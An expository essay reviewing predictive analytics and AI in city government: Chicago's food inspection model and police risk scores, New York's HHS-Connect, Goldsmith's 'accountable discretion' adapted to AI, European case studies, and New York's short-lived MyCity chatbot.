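Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) made the first independent study of the project, *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, and found that a restaurant's score depended most on which inspector had last visited it. The city had sorted inspectors into six groups named after colours to protect their identities. The purple group had found critical violations in 41% of its inspections and the brown group in 2%. The model's weights imply that, for two restaurants with otherwise identical records, the odds of a violation were about 17 times higher if the last inspector was purple rather than brown.

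All 99 restaurants last inspected by the purple group were among the first 234 on the model's list. Inspectors cited 43 of them for critical violations, a much higher rate than the 16% in the trial as a whole, so knowing who had last inspected a restaurant helped the model predict citations. But purple inspectors may have been stricter, or they may have worked in areas with worse restaurants, and the records aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. If strictness is the reason, a clean restaurant could move up the list because its last inspector was strict, and a dirty one could move down because its last inspector overlooked the dirt. Kannan and colleagues recommended removing information about inspectors from the model.

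They also questioned an assumption behind the 7.4-day figure. The simulation treats a violation found in late October as if an inspector could have found it in early September. That is reasonable for a missing sink but not for a refrigerator that broke down a week before the inspection. Violations involving food temperature and storage were more common in summer, so the date of a visit can affect what an inspector finds.

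The health department began using the model in January 2015. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that if the model was catching hazards earlier, inspectors responding to complaints should have found no more violations than before. Instead, violations became more common in both routine and complaint inspections. Officials thought this might be because they had changed the inspection programme on the state's advice. The model may still have helped, but these figures can't show whether it did.

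The share of visits that find a violation is a poor measure of success because it rises when inspectors choose better targets, but also when restaurants get worse. Chicago also tried FINDER, which used Google users' searches and location data to identify places where people might have caught food poisoning. Between November 2016 and March 2017, inspectors found a critical violation in 52.3% of FINDER inspections, compared with 22.7% of routine ones. But FINDER led to only 132 inspections, in which inspectors found about 69 places with violations, while they found more than 2,100 in 9,495 routine inspections.

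Inspectors' habits distort any model that learns from past inspections, because the records contain only what someone looked for, noticed and wrote down. Chicago was partly protected because every restaurant eventually got a visit, and a low score only delayed it. A city that visited only the places with high scores would never find out what it had missed elsewhere, and its next model would learn from even more one-sided records.

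### Scoring people

The book's introduction has a section called "Coordinated, Precision Crime Fighting", though the heading doesn't name a city. Chicago's police had been trying to predict violence since before the book appeared. They spent $3.8 million in federal grants on models that estimated how likely a person was to shoot someone or be shot, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The office found that the scores were unreliable, officers were badly trained and controls were lacking. The research organisation RAND studied a list the police launched in 2013 and found that it had saved no lives, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

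Police and outreach workers used the scores to decide whom to visit with warnings and offers of help. But the scores also appeared in arrest records, and officers used them to choose people for targeted busts, according to the Daily Herald. The list included people who had never been charged with a violent crime. An undeserved high score can do more harm here than in restaurant inspections, because it may lead to a police raid rather than an early inspection. In August 2019, the department told the inspector general that it would stop using the program when the grant ran out the following month.

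Analysts in its newer district centres watch maps and camera feeds to help officers respond to crime, rather than giving individuals such scores. Route Fifty's *How tech helps Chicago keep a lid on crime* (2019) covers a report that called the centres promising.

### HHS-Connect and the privacy of joined records

New York began joining records about people before Flowers arrived. Bloomberg set up HHS-Connect under the City of New York's *Executive Order No. 114* (2008), which covered nine agencies, including those for hospitals, homelessness, children's services, probation and jails. The city planned to spend $86 million on the first phase, according to Government Technology's *New York City Integrates Social Services to Better Serve Citizens*. People don't have building numbers, so the system compared demographic details to decide which records in different databases belonged to the same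 client.

A portal called Worker Connect then let caseworkers see the matched records. They could look up a client's address, household and benefits, and sometimes find a birth certificate the client had already given another agency, so the client didn't have to bring it in again. Harvard Magazine described links to school records, but *Data Integration and Cross-Agency Collaboration* (Yaroni and Ross, 2014) reports that the Department of Education had not contributed any data as of January 2014.

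The same records helped child protection workers find a child and learn who lived in the household. That might save a child in danger, but information a family had given to get help with rent or food could also reach someone investigating the parents. A family who feared this might not ask for help.

By 2011 the system linked information on four million residents, and people worried about misuse and about how many city workers would have access. IAPP's *City Database Sparks Concern* (2011), a news summary from an association of privacy professionals, quotes the reply of Linda Gibbs, the deputy mayor in charge: "Not everybody is allowed to see the big picture." To get access, an agency had to explain in writing which data it wanted, who would use them and for what purpose, and lawyers for the agencies that held the data had to approve. Staff then saw a snapshot of the approved information,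 and Worker Connect did not store the records.

Goldsmith told Harvard Magazine that such systems gave caseworkers more information but left the decision to them, unlike a score card on which "1 plus 3 plus 5 means remove the kid from the home". This addresses the fear that a formula will break up families, but not the objection to caseworkers seeing the records in the first place. In his summary of the book, Goldsmith also praised predictive tools that could help Indiana determine which children in need of services were "most in danger". A caseworker could overrule such a prediction, but might find it hard to leave a child at home after a computer had flagged the case.

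In *Worker Connect* (2015), Yaroni, Anthony-North and Kang-Brown evaluated the portal for the Vera Institute of Justice, a non-profit research organisation that the city had hired. About 80% of the active users who answered their survey found the portal helpful, mostly for checking clients' details. Only about 30% used it to coordinate with other agencies, though this was one of its main purposes. Some users wanted a way to flag records they believed were wrong. The researchers asked workers what they thought of the portal and did not measure whether families were better off.

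Privacy objections have continued. The New York Civil Liberties Union has warned that police could access sensitive health and family data through MyCity, a later city portal.

### After the first mayors

Flowers left city government for Enigma, a data company, but his office, the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics, continued after Bloomberg's departure. Its *Open Data for All* describes the office's work with the parks department on a public data event in June 2016. HHS-Connect moved to the Mayor's Office of Operations in 2014 and merged the next year with the unit that handled social service contracts. Vera's researchers interviewed agency leaders, some of them new to their jobs, and found them only "peripherally aware" of Worker Connect.

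Staff in Chicago's health and technology departments were still maintaining the food inspection project in 2019, according to Kannan and colleagues. By then a new food code had changed the violation categories that the model had learned to predict. Kannan and colleagues advised the city to match the old categories to the new ones so that it could keep learning from its earlier inspections.

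## Employee judgement and accountability, from the 2014 book to AI

Chicago's model could help inspectors reach risky restaurants sooner, but it did not affect how they carried out inspections. Soon after the Chicago trial, Goldsmith complained in a Data-Smart City Solutions column, *Analytics with a Side of Discretion*, that inspectors still worked through rigid checklists. He said better predictions would achieve little if the rules stopped inspectors from using their judgment.

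Campbell and Goldsmith (2016), in *Restoring Trust in the Responsive City*, distinguish rules, which draw a clear line and are easy to enforce, from standards, which state a goal and leave the worker to apply it. Suppose a city has a rule that inspectors must fine any restaurant whose cheese is above a set temperature. A supervisor can check their work from the thermometer readings alone. If the city instead sets a standard, telling inspectors to fine restaurants that put customers at risk, an inspector can spare an owner whose cheese has just come off the delivery van. But her supervisor has to know about the van to judge whether she was right, and a dishonest inspector could invent a delivery to spare a friend. The usual view is that a city must trade ease of enforcement against room for judgement.

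Goldsmith and Crawford's answer is accountable discretion, in which employees get more freedom to judge while data keeps their decisions open to review. The idea has its own section in the book's fifth chapter, *The Responsive Employee*. In a video about the book, Goldsmith said that the trade-offs between accountability and discretion were "not necessarily so sharp as they were before", a modest claim that still allows for some trade-off.

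Goldsmith's 2014 Manhattan Institute report describes how GPS-equipped phones and tablets available at the time recorded where employees worked and how long each task took, and alerted supervisors to the best and worst performers. A supervisor might use such data to spot a road crew that spends the afternoon parked, but would learn little from it about whether an inspector judged a kitchen well.

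Goldsmith later borrowed a better tool, the "documented exception", from the law professor William Simon and others. It came out of child welfare reform. In Campbell and Goldsmith's version, an inspector finds a trivial violation, decides that nobody is in danger, writes no ticket and logs the exception on a tablet. Her manager can see the entry at once and decide whether she used her discretion properly. This doesn't require AI, though a manager with dozens of inspectors would have many entries to read.

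### What AI adds

Goldsmith adapted the idea of accountable discretion to AI with Juncheng Yang, a doctoral student at Harvard. *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2024) credited the concept to the 2014 book. They published a fuller version, *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2026), in the journal Urban Governance. According to its abstract, the article "introduces the concept of accountable discretion", but the text again credits Goldsmith and Crawford. The article adds an account of how AI might change who decides what, with five principles for managing the change.

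Goldsmith illustrates the mechanism with a story from his time as New York's deputy mayor. A restaurant owner in Queens was furious that health inspectors had fined him for leaving mozzarella out of the refrigerator while he made pizzas. Goldsmith imagines the same visit with AI in *Government AI, the Road to More Bureaucratic Discretion and Accountability* (2026), which first appeared in the New York journal Vital City. The inspector sees from the restaurant's record that this is a first offence in an otherwise clean kitchen. She gives a warning and explains how to comply, and the system records who made the decision and why.

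Software then compares her decisions with those of other inspectors and picks out the few that deserve a second look. If she gives warnings at twice the rate of her peers in similar neighbourhoods, her supervisor has a coaching conversation with her. The city can also see if fines in one borough follow the owner's race more closely than the seriousness of the violation. AI would therefore help before the decision, by finding the history, and afterwards, by reading more files than any supervisor could.

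However, the history may mislead her. Chicago's inspectors differed so widely in how often they found violations that a clean record may only mean the last inspector was lenient.

AI also cannot give an inspector permission to issue a warning where the code requires a fine. Goldsmith recalls another case, in which residents wanted a walk signal retimed so that older people could cross a wide street safely, but the traffic engineering manual did not allow it. Crash data would help an engineer choose the timing only after someone changed the manual. Goldsmith accepts this, and wants cities to update civil service and management rules at the same time. He expects state law, decades of litigation and sceptical unions to make that difficult.

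### What an unusual pattern can show

Suppose inspectors in similar neighbourhoods issue warnings in 20% of visits, and one inspector does so in 40%. Over 100 visits, she gives 40 warnings, while a typical peer would give about 20. Chance alone would typically move the peer's count by about four in either direction, which is called the standard error. Her count is five standard errors higher, so luck is very unlikely to explain the difference.

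Over ten visits she gives four warnings instead of two, a gap of only about 1.6 standard errors. Roughly one ordinary inspector in eight would give four or more by chance. In a team of 50, software that flagged everyone at that level would wrongly flag about six people.

Neither figure shows whether she was wrong. She may visit more new restaurants, whose owners deserve a first warning, or her peers may be too quick to fine people. An inspector who gives warnings in exactly 20% of visits could give them all to the wrong restaurants without attracting attention. To find out whether an inspector judged well, a supervisor would have to study the cases or send a second inspector. If inspectors learn that an unusual rate leads to a talk with the boss, their safest course is to stay near the average, and the city would then have replaced a rule with an unofficial quota.

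### More of both

Goldsmith and Yang draw the trade-off between accountability and discretion as a curve showing the most discretion a city can allow at each level of accountability. A city that moves along the curve gains some of one and loses some of the other. They argue that AI could push the whole curve outward, allowing more of both, because supervisors would see more and workers would know more.

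A city with that option could still use the same tools to watch its employees more closely while leaving their freedom unchanged or reducing it. The diagram isn't based on data, and Goldsmith and Yang advise against measuring accountable discretion as a score or percentage, so it's hard to see how anyone could show that a real city's curve had moved.

In a 2026 interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, Goldsmith put it differently: "discretion doesn't disappear. It moves." Some moves to the people who oversee the work, some to the people who design the systems, and frontline workers keep the rest. On this account, an inspector could have less discretion than before even if the city as a whole had more.

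Goldsmith and Yang also distinguish three kinds of accountability: political (to superiors), professional (to colleagues and the standards of the occupation), and participatory (to residents). AI can strengthen one of these and weaken another. Commanders in Brazil's Environmental Military Police can follow patrols and check officers' logs in real time, which makes officers more answerable to them. But officers reported that the system's dashboards drew their attention to measures such as how often they patrolled, and away from their own judgement of a situation.

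The article's examples for residents are mostly chatbots. Norway's Kommune-Kari answers questions about municipal services at any hour, and staff study its anonymised logs to learn what confuses people. Chatbots like this make information easier to get, but a resident who understands a decision still needs a way to contest it.

The five principles are mainly about who controls the tools. Cities should train all their staff to use AI, so that power doesn't shift to managers and technical specialists. They should revise job descriptions and union agreements, perhaps through temporary pilots that protect people's jobs. They should audit their data and protect residents' privacy. A person should have the final say and be able to override the software without penalty, and residents should help oversee the systems. Goldsmith and Yang acknowledge that such safeguards can fail. Public registers of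 algorithms, such as those in Amsterdam and Helsinki, are typically voluntary and often leave out policing and fraud detection.

### Evidence from Europe

Goldsmith and Yang's article is conceptual and takes its cases from other people's studies. In Valencia, Spain, the regional government's SALER system looks for financial irregularities in public contracts. Civil servants treat its alerts as a starting point, can override them, and tell technical staff how to improve the warning signs. Danish job centres use software that predicts who is at risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers can reject its suggestions, and they discuss borderline cases together.

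In two Swedish municipalities, software handles routine checks on applications for social assistance. This let caseworkers in Mölndal concentrate on their clients and gave those in Malmö time for more follow-up meetings. Caseworkers also helped design the automated rules, and Goldsmith and Yang think this gave the caseworkers a sense of ownership.

People kept the power to decide in each place, which counts against the fear that software inevitably takes over. But Goldsmith and Yang report no measure of whether the decisions got better. The Swedish case is also weak evidence about generative AI because it relied heavily on rule-based automation, which, as they acknowledge, cannot learn.

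In the same studies, however, SALER's users had trouble interpreting its logic and were unsure who was responsible, and Danish caseworkers said that the scores encouraged attention to "easier" clients. Goldsmith and Yang cite similar evidence from Swiss employment agencies. Caseworkers have this incentive because they can show quick results by helping people who would soon have found work anyway. They keep their discretion, but using it this way hurts the clients who most need help.

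Brayne and Christin found that legal professionals resisted algorithms by dragging their feet and obscuring data. Goldsmith and Yang cite this study in one passage to show how discretion can become harder to see and reduce accountability, and in another to show how such resistance helps preserve professional judgment. Both readings are reasonable, but together they describe the old trade-off between discretion and accountability, because these professionals kept their freedom by making their work harder to inspect.

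Goldsmith and Yang call for studies to test the idea. Researchers could interview officials about how free they feel, then compare their answers with records from systems such as Boston's 311, which log the timing of decisions, approvals and overrides. Cities often restrict access to these records or document them badly.

### Deference, blame and surveillance

Samantha Shorey is more doubtful about what happens when software advises public employees. Her report *AI and Government Workers* (2025), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, cites research from other sectors in which people tended to defer to an algorithm even when other information contradicted it. Goldsmith and Yang's 2024 paper instead cites a study by Selten and colleagues in which officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their own judgment. Neither habit suits accountable discretion, which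 requires employees to use their own judgment and to correct it when it is wrong.

Time pressure makes employees more likely to defer to AI. Shorey describes a tool that Nevada was developing to draft rulings on a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals. A state employee would approve or override each ruling, but legal experts warned that these reviewers might feel they had to hurry.

Shorey also argues that workers learn much of what they need from talking to people. If a chatbot conducts the interview, an employee may still be allowed to overrule the software but no longer know enough to do it well. She also cites Ben Green, the critic of "tech goggles", who argues that requiring human oversight makes the worker responsible instead of the company that made the tool or the agency that chose it. A log of who decided what would make it easy to blame the inspector for following the software's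 bad advice.

Goldsmith concedes much of this. He warns against managers who "rubber-stamp whatever the algorithm suggests", and wants staff training and simple ways for residents to challenge a decision. When the Harvard Kennedy School asked him whether current audits, regulations and public input were equipped to deal with AI, he answered, "Not fully." He also worried that many governments treat AI as something to buy, when they need to reorganise the work around it. These conditions are sensible, but only a city that was already unusually well run would meet them all.

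He is less specific about surveillance. He told the school that cities must set "clear limits on monitoring", but not where those limits should be. His 2024 paper with Yang suggests that AI could review recorded conversations with the public to check whether officials' language was neutral. Many employees would find this intrusive.

Closer monitoring is easier to defend where money is at stake. In Vital City's *Artificial Intelligence, Actual Integrity*, Goldsmith and a former New York investigations commissioner discuss the city's housing authority, where staff could order repairs costing less than $10,000 through a quick process. Tenants without hot water need that speed, but in 2024 prosecutors charged a record number of people at a single agency with corruption over such orders. AI could look for employees who keep choosing the same contractors, while the city keeps the quick process.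 Goldsmith and the former commissioner propose that investigators use AI on a specific person only after they have reasonable suspicion. But a search for unusual employees has to examine everyone's decisions before there is reasonable suspicion of anyone.

### New York's chatbot

New York's best-known experiment with generative AI bypassed employees. In autumn 2023 Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched a chatbot to help business owners understand city rules, as part of MyCity, the portal that also raised privacy objections. Journalists from The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot and found that it gave unlawful advice. It told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct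 minimum wage.

Adams admitted there were problems but kept the chatbot online, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The city improved some answers, appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take, and told users not to treat its responses as legal advice. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February.

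Today's models are far more capable than those of 2023, so the chatbot's mistakes are a poor guide to what a new one would get wrong. The city's response is more instructive. Reporters, not the city's own reviewers, exposed the errors, and the disclaimer left business owners to bear the risk of relying on the city's answers. The chatbot then stayed online for almost two years, until a new mayor needed to save money.

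In *Government AI*, Goldsmith proposes a "single AI-powered front door" for people opening restaurants in New York. It would take a family's information once, in any language, and send it to every office that needs it. He doesn't mention MyCity. Routing forms is safer than giving legal advice, but someone would still have to check that they reached the right offices.

### Analysis without analysts

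Goldsmith also wants to change how departments review their performance. In Compstat and its imitators, a chief questions subordinates about figures that specialists have prepared. In the Data-Smart City Pod episode *Generative AI and the Possibility Government*, he called such programmes hierarchical and outdated. He first developed his alternative, StatGPT, in 2023. StatGPT is meant to let every city employee analyse data with generative AI, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *StatGPT* page.

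In *Next Level Responsiveness*, published in July, Goldsmith and Swope (2026) suggest that a traffic engineer could ask AI in ordinary language how many drivers ran a red light at a certain junction, then retime the signal without waiting for a quarterly report. They add that someone dealing with rats on one street could have AI search restaurant inspection, rubbish collection and street lighting records for likely causes.

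This is a change from 2014, when a question that crossed departments needed a team like Mike Flowers's. But an employee who gets a plausible answer about rats in seconds may not know what to check. It took independent researchers to notice how much Chicago's restaurant scores depended on the previous inspector. Other obstacles have barely changed. Goldsmith still blames rules from the Progressive era, and he writes that most city data remains in separate, ageing systems. He says quicker answers "will just be faster wrong answers" until cities fix that.

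Goldsmith and Swope also hope to spare residents the work of complaining. They call meetings and letters high-burden feedback, and a quick poll or a texted photo of a pothole low-burden. "No-burden" feedback, which comes from social media posts, cameras and sensors, is much the same as the passive sensing Goldsmith called for in 2022. In Los Angeles, software from the company Zencity captures about 10 million posts, comments and other interactions a month. People who post, like people who call 311, are not a representative sample of the city, and residents who don't know the city is collecting this feedback can't correct officials who misinterpret it.

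Boston has experimented with using AI to simulate the people who answer a city survey. Santiago Garces, the city's chief information officer, said on the podcast that a colleague's simulation had predicted the overall results "pretty well", though he called the research preliminary. Simulated residents could help fill gaps in a survey, but they can't report new problems, such as a streetlight that went out last night.

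The paper's fullest example is Sugar Land, Texas, a Houston suburb of 120,000 people. In surveys, residents said they were happy with every service except public transport, so the city paid a company to run subsidised vans on demand. Satisfaction with public transport then rose by 50%. When new council members questioned the $10 million investment, the city manager quickly produced an analysis of residents' comments that showed continued support.

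The manager had to account for the spending, and he had evidence. But Goldsmith and Swope don't give the starting level, so a 50% rise could mean from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. They also don't report how many people rode the vans or what each trip cost. The city used Zencity's platform to run its surveys and analyse the comments, so it relied on one vendor's tools both to learn of the problem and to judge the solution. Goldsmith and Swope quote Zencity's chief executive praising the approach. They rightly leave the question of value to local leaders, because residents can like a van service and still prefer to spend the $10 million on something else.

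Goldsmith and Crawford want cities to rely less on counts of potholes filled and more on "trust-based indicators", such as residents' satisfaction with their roads. This would address the old complaint that departments measure activity instead of results. But it would also give officials a reason to hide bad news, since people in the Boston experiment trusted the city less when its website showed the backlog.
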